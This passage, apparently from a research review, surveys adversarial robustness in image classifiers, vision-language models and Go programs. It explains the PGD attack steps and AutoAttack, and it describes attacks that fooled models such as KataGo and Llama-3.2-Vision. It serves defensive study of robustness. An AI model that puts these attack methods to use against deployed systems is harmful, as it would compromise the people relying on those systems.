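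The theorem covers every network of the given architecture, including those that training could never reach. It therefore describes a limit on size, like the exponential lower bounds in the previous section, more than a defect of gradient descent. P is also the largest number of straight pieces that the architecture can produce along a line, so a small network cannot follow a rule that changes too often along that line. Bastounis and colleagues explain that a network can still fit the data by relying on a feature that correlates with the label but that a tiny perturbation can change. Adversarial training cannot help unless the architecture changes.

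How much this matters in practice depends on C, the size of the network and the number of examples. The theorem does not give C a value, but suppose it is 1. For two hidden layers of 100 units, P is 10,201, and the theorem needs about a million examples to guarantee a single failure. With a billion examples, it guarantees failures near 98 of them. For three hidden layers of 1,000 units, it needs about 30 trillion examples to guarantee even one failure, far more than any image collection contains.

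The stable network's guarantee is also weak. It covers only balls of radius (C·n/p)^−4, where n is the larger of the two sample sizes and p is the allowed probability of failure. With n = 1,000, p = 0.1 and C = 1, the radius is 10^−16, whereas one brightness step is about 0.004. The theorem rules out a fixed network that stays stable for every such task and any amount of data, but it does not explain why a large image classifier fails under perturbations of 8/255. It also does not support Yao, because the remedy is a larger network.

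### Useful features that an attacker can change

Bastounis and colleagues connect the unstable features in their proof to an explanation that Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019. On this view, images contain many patterns that indicate the class but are too faint for people to notice. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a network uses these patterns, and an attacker can change them without changing what a person sees.

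A made-up task shows why a network would do this. Let the label y be 1 or −1. One input value is large and agrees with the label 90% of the time. Each of another 3,071 values equals 0.05y plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them predicts the label with only 52% accuracy, but their average is right 99.7% of the time, so a network trained for accuracy will rely on the average. An attacker who shifts each of the 3,071 values by 0.1 against the label, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, flips the average's usual sign and reduces accuracy to 0.3%. The large value is unchanged, so a person who looks only at it sees no difference.

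To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network assigned them a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. Nearly all of these labels look wrong to a person, yet the new network classified unaltered images correctly far more often than chance. The perturbations must therefore contain information about the classes that also holds for real images.

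On this explanation, fragility comes from both the data and the demand for accuracy. If this explanation is right, different networks trained on the same images will share weaknesses, because they learn the same faint patterns. Making a network ignore those patterns would remove the fragility, but it would also lower accuracy on unaltered inputs by an amount that depends on the task. Accuracy would fall from 99.7% to 90% in the made-up task, but hardly at all on the clusters that Frei and colleagues studied.

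### Many features in few units

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the cause lies in how a network stores what it has learned. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often treat each feature, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in the space of a layer's values. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles. But most features are absent from most inputs, so a network can store many more than 20 by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Overlapping features interfere with each other a little, but this is usually harmless because few are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many features so that all their interference falls on one target.

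If a layer with 20 dimensions stores 100 features as directions of length 1, a feature's squared overlaps with all 100, including itself, add up to at least 5 on average. The most effective perturbation of a given length then moves a typical feature's reading at least √5, or about 2.2, times as far as it would without overlaps. This calculation covers one linear layer and ignores the thresholds that suppress small interference in a network. The amplification could build up over several layers.

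Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often the features were present, since rare features are easier to pack together. Perturbations of 10% of the average input's length did more damage as superposition increased, except that the damage dipped markedly where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

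Nobody can yet control or directly measure the amount of superposition in a full-sized network. Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly in ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's values from a few active features at a time, and found that the autoencoders made smaller errors on more robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other plausible cause. But a network that had learned to ignore faint patterns would also have fewer features to store, as the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues predicts. The two accounts are compatible, since the faint patterns may be among the features that a network packs together.

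The two explanations differ on whether a larger network should be more robust. If crowding is the main problem, more units per feature should make a network more robust without loss of accuracy, whereas removing superposition at a fixed size reduces its capacity. If the faint patterns are the problem, extra units alone should not help, because the network would still gain accuracy by using those patterns. Experiments by Vardi and colleagues are some evidence against relying on size alone, since networks with 8,000 units were about as fragile as networks with 100. However, those networks learned random labels for random points, so they had no real features to store.

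## Measured robustness of trained models and of human vision

Larger networks should be more robust if overlapping features cause fragility, but less robust if Yao is right. Measurements of trained networks can test both predictions, at least for the kinds of network people have built.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, made a milder claim than Yao's in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It argued that the most capable systems at any given time may be especially likely to be vulnerable. Making a system more robust seems to make it less accurate, so a developer who wants the most accurate system has to give up some robustness. Unlike Yao's claim, this doesn't imply that robustness falls when a network grows and nothing else changes. It could be true even if larger networks were easier to make robust, and FAR.AI itself notes that greater capability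 often improves robustness.

### Training on attacks and testing with them

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower its average loss on the training images. Adversarial training first replaces each image x with the most damaging version of it that a search can find. It tries to minimise the average, over all training examples, of

max Loss(f_θ(x + δ), y), where δ ranges over all perturbations with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

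No efficient method finds this maximum exactly, so researchers approximate it with a search called projected gradient descent (PGD). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran it as follows for a radius of 8/255:

1. Add a random perturbation within the radius to the image.
2. Work out, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move every value by 2/255 in that direction.
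3. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original.
4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 ten times in all, then adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the resulting image.

With the search, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The search can also miss the worst perturbation. Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial training therefore minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss and gives no guarantee against better attacks.

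Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without making the network more stable, so a test that relies on one gradient-based attack will overrate them. AutoAttack reduces this risk by combining four attacks that need no tuning. They include improved versions of PGD, which uses the gradient, and Square Attack, which tries random changes instead. A network counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the current standard tool.

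AutoAttack gives an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where its four attacks fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists several scores that were later corrected downward. One network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% after attacks adapted to its defence. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. Certified accuracy gives a lower limit, and for one small network on the leaderboard the two limits are close, at 32.24% and 32.64%, though that network classifies only 45% of unaltered images correctly.

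### From 0% to 75% on CIFAR-10

The ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and 0% under attack at 8/255. In 2018 an early adversarially trained network reached 44% under attack. By 2023 the best result was 71%, and most of the later gains came with large numbers of artificial training images. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024 using 300 million generated images, or 6,000 for every real image in the training set.

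The record has hardly changed since. RobustBench still ranked their network first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) did the same in June. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported a slightly higher figure, 74.97%, for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

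| Network | Unaltered images correct | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial training with 20 million generated images (2024) | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Vision transformer, Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |

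RobustBench lists the ordinary network and the one with 67.73% accuracy on attacked images under the same architecture, but their developers trained them differently. Networks with the same architecture can represent essentially the same functions, so expressive power cannot explain why the first fails on every attacked image and the second on only about a third.

A quarter of the test images still defeat the best networks. To find out whether more resources would close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. They then fitted the formula

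loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. Versions of the formula also allow for the quality of the generated images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, so larger networks do better within this method of training. For the most efficient use of computing power, N and D should grow at nearly the same rate. A hundredfold increase in computation would pay for about nine times as many parameters and eleven times as many images.

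Adding parameters without adding training images is an inefficient use of computation. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for an earlier network with 267 million. The two took about the same amount of computation to train, but the smaller one was trained on more images.

The constant E is the loss that remains when the network and the dataset are both infinitely large. It corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 90%, even if the generated images are perfect. Coming close to this maximum would take about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 modern AI chips. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations. The forecast therefore extends a fitted curve over a billionfold increase in computation, which makes the maximum uncertain. The curve also describes only one family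 of networks trained in one way, so it shows that scaling up this approach is impractical but does not limit what a better approach could achieve.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

FAR.AI's milder claim has better support. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of 186 robust models from RobustBench with that of ordinarily trained models on the same datasets. Each robust model was compared with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture and with the best ordinary model on record.

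| Benchmark | Robust models | Average robust accuracy | Average gap to a similar ordinary network | Average gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | −7.6 points | −12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | −3.5 points | −7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | −17.5 points | −29.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | −8.5 points | −17.9 points |

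The gaps are differences in accuracy on unaltered images. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a percentage point. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but the average gaps are still 4 to 14 points among exact matches. Many robust networks trained on millions of extra images that most of their ordinary counterparts did not have, so robust training may reduce accuracy by more than these figures suggest.

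The loss of accuracy depends on the dataset and is worst on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. ImageNet has far more images, but they are much larger. Robust accuracy on ImageNet is below 50% on average, even at half the usual radius. This fits the resolution experiments, in which larger versions of the same pictures were easier to attack.

A network's robustness and its accuracy on unaltered images also depend on how much data and training it gets. When Wu and colleagues trained their vision transformer on the real CIFAR-10 images alone, it classified 77.2% of unaltered test images correctly and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine generated images for every real one, the figures were 94.4% and 73.8%. On unaltered images, their largest network, trained for longest, is more accurate than the ordinary network at the top of the CIFAR-10 table, whose robust accuracy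 is 0%, but 3.7 points less accurate than the best ordinary model.

So a developer who cares only about accuracy on unaltered images still has a reason to skip adversarial training, as FAR.AI suggested. But accuracy and robustness both rise when a developer adds data and computation to adversarial training, which is hard to reconcile with a law that one must fall as the other rises.

### What size does without robust training

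All of the larger networks in the scaling study had adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) instead tested 36 widely used image models whose developers had mostly pursued accuracy on unaltered pictures. The models had between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters and had trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet pictures with colour shifts, overlaid geometric patterns, blur and other distortions, added artistic renditions of the same objects, and measured how often each model misclassified these pictures.

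Models with ten times as many parameters had failure rates 13.4 percentage points lower on average, and models trained on ten times as many images had failure rates 3.2 points lower. Larger models usually train on more data, so each figure partly reflects the other factor. After separating the two, the researchers attributed 12.5 points to size and only 0.5 to the amount of data. The choice of data mattered more than the amount. The model with the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, had trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and some models trained on 155 times as many did no better.

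These results contradict the idea that larger models are more fragile in general. But the distortions were random or the same for every model, rather than chosen to do the most damage to a particular one. Resistance to them is therefore closer to resistance to noise than to robust accuracy at 8/255.

Making a model larger does little by itself to protect it against worst-case perturbations. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions about images, using 200 pictures that other researchers had perturbed by up to 16/255 to fool a different set of networks. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, which has 90 billion parameters, identified 63.5% of the original pictures from a list of 1,000 labels, but only 27% of the perturbed ones. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B fell from 57% to 13%. Delta2-LLaVA, a much smaller model whose developers had used adversarial training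 throughout, scored 62% on both sets, though it chose from a list of only 30 labels.

The same study examined whether a model becomes more robust if it does more computation before answering. Zaremba and colleagues had found in 2025 that longer reasoning made language models much harder to attack with text. With perturbed images it helped far less. Attacks on OpenAI's o1 succeeded 46% of the time at first and still succeeded 39% of the time at the longest reasoning they showed. McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only if the model can make enough sense of the perturbed image to reason about it. They asked three versions of one model to answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning:

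| Model | Adversarial training | Original pictures: direct answer | Original: with reasoning | Perturbed pictures: direct answer | Perturbed: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | Brief, of the image-processing part only | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Throughout | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Reasoning helped all three models on the original pictures. On the perturbed ones, it clearly helped only the two with adversarial training. The ordinary model gained 6.5 points, or 13 pictures, which is too few to pass the researchers' strict test of statistical significance, though the gain may well be real. The 90-billion-parameter model gained half a point.

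A stronger test let the attacker use each model's own gradient. In one case, the attacker tried to make the model describe a picture of a football as a cube. The researchers added an instruction to trust an accurate written description over the picture, and repeated the description up to five times to give the model more text to process. At a very large radius of 64/255, the average number of attack steps needed to fool Delta2-LLaVA rose from 25 to 63, compared with a rise from about 6 to 7 for the ordinary model. The perturbation that fooled Delta2-LLaVA made the ball look like a cube, whereas the one that fooled the ordinary model looked like noise on a round ball.

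Making a model larger thus improves its resistance to common distortions, even with no other change. Larger networks, more data and longer reasoning have also improved resistance to worst-case perturbations, but these gains have so far depended mainly on some robust training.

### Defended Go programs

Go is a useful comparison because the best programs play far better than any person and are already trained by playing against an opponent. An attacker cannot make small changes to the board, as in the usual adversarial example, but can train a second program to seek out positions that the first one misjudges. One such program beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games by getting it to build a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a tactic that amateurs can learn to defend against.

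Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, by KataGo's developer, was to add positions with such rings to its training, which stopped the original attacker completely. New attackers still won 91% of games with a different trick, and 56% with a larger ring even when KataGo searched very deeply. The second defence was to train attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one won 81% of games after less than 5% as much training computation. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which did not remove the weakness either.

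Superhuman skill therefore did not make the programs robust, and training against known attacks did not protect them well against new variants. The defences did make attacks harder when the program searched more deeply. The study does not show whether a robust Go program is impossible, since it covers three defences for one family of programs.

### How many images a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a single property that would explain why some networks are robust and others fragile. For each class, they consider the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with over 90% probability. For an ordinary network, this set includes a vast number of images that look like pure noise to a person. If the "cat" set spreads through nearly the whole space of images,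 every picture of a dog must lie close to it.

To sample the set, they start with an image of random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that most increases the network's probability for the class. They keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, and stop as soon as the probability passes 90%. After collecting many such images, they measure in how many directions the images vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main directions of variation, the participation ratio is

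(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, this ratio is k. As a check, the researchers estimated the dimension from each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, a method that underestimates the dimension when it is high.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. The method based on neighbours gave about 20 for the photographs. On the larger images of ImageNet, an ordinary network's classes had over 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, while the photographs had about 20. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, accepted an equally large variety of images for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

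A calculation shows how the dimension of a class could affect robustness. Suppose a class fills a flat d-dimensional patch in a D-dimensional space of images. The distance from a random image to the patch depends only on the D − d directions that the patch does not cover, and each adds 1/6 on average to the squared distance. With D = 3,072, a 20-dimensional patch is about 22.6 away and a 3,060-dimensional one about 1.4. A perturbation of 8/255 in every value has length 1.7, which is enough to cover the second distance but not the first. Real patches have edges, which makes both distances larger, but the large difference between them remains.

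The researchers then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% upwards. The more robust networks tended to have classes of lower dimension, and random images lay farther from those classes. A set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks still had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the classes of lowest dimension (80 to 140) produced a few samples that a person could recognise as a horse, a dog or a deer. Nearly all samples from less robust networks looked like noise.

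Salvatore and colleagues conclude that nobody can solve adversarial examples without reducing the dimension of machine classes to that of human classes. The correlation does not establish this, partly because of how they measure dimension. Each search starts from random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions, and ends at the first image the network classifies confidently. In a fragile network the search is very short, so the samples are still almost pure noise and the measured dimension is close to 3,072. The measurement may therefore partly reflect the network's fragility instead of identifying what causes it.

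Adversarial training could also lower the dimension and raise robustness through separate mechanisms. Distinguishing these possibilities would require reducing the dimension directly and checking whether robustness increases. None of the 18 networks was trained with a method designed to reduce the dimension directly.

A low dimension is also not strictly necessary for robustness. In the earlier example of plain grey images, one class is darker than 0.4 and the other is brighter than 0.6. Suppose a classifier judges any image by its average brightness, with a decision boundary at 0.5, and its confidence in "bright" passes 90% at 0.55. Starting from noise with an average of 0.5, the search raises every value by about 0.05 and stops. The samples are still noise and vary in about 3,071 directions, while the real images of the class form a line with one dimension. Yet the classifier is right about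 every image in the task, even under attack, because a perturbation of 8/255 changes the average by at most 0.031. Its "bright" class includes very many meaningless images, but none of them is close to a real image of the other class.

Photographs of cats and dogs are much harder to separate than shades of grey, and the hypothesis could still be true of them. It would then be a property of natural images and of the networks that classify them well, rather than a consequence of high dimension in general. Experiments can test for such a property.

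### Whether people have adversarial examples

Human vision is capable and apparently stable. The perturbations that reduce an ordinary network to 0% accuracy hardly affect what a person sees, so capable perception does not have to be fragile in the way ordinary networks are. But the comparison is uneven, because the attacker computes those perturbations from the network's gradient, and nobody can compute the gradient of a brain. FAR.AI's article suggests that people may have adversarial examples too, which are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and the brain's workings are largely hidden.

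Researchers have tried to get around this by attacking networks and showing the altered images to people. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues perturbed pictures to fool several ordinary networks at once, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The perturbations pushed people's answers towards the wrong class. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, perturbations made to fool ordinary networks fool people only when viewing time is limited.

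In 2023 Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and asked an easier question. They showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two brightness steps. This slight preference is a much weaker effect than naming the wrong object.

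Gaziv and colleagues found a larger effect in the same year, using detailed photographs from ImageNet and small perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm. Perturbations from robustly trained networks often changed the category that people reported, while perturbations of the same size from ordinary networks had almost no effect. Extra viewing time did not always prevent these errors. As a network becomes more robust, its remaining weaknesses seem to become more like ours, a pattern that the cube-shaped football also fits.

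In 2022, Guo and colleagues measured the responses of neurons in the visual system of monkeys, rather than the animals' behaviour. They searched for small changes to an image that would disturb a neuron's response as much as possible, and found the neurons about as sensitive as the units of robustly trained networks. A disturbed neuron does not necessarily mean that the animal sees the wrong object, since many neurons contribute to recognition. Still, the result counts against the idea that brains are stable because every part of them is stable.

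Bartoldson and colleagues tested people on the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research team tried to classify these attacked images, then the unaltered versions. Based on the published totals, they classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, and they did about 25 percentage points better on the unaltered versions. If they also classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, as the network did, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

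That figure is close to the ceiling of about 90% predicted for networks, and both may have the same cause. The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants, or one confident person, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else. The others no longer showed any clear object. We shouldn't expect any classifier to give the original label for such images, so part of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 comes from the benchmark rather than the networks.

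Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, a difference of 17 points. The estimate for people is rough because it comes from only three participants, all from the research team. It is also probably too high as a measure of worst-case human robustness, because AutoAttack searched for changes that would fool the network. A search aimed at people could have found other changes that fooled them.
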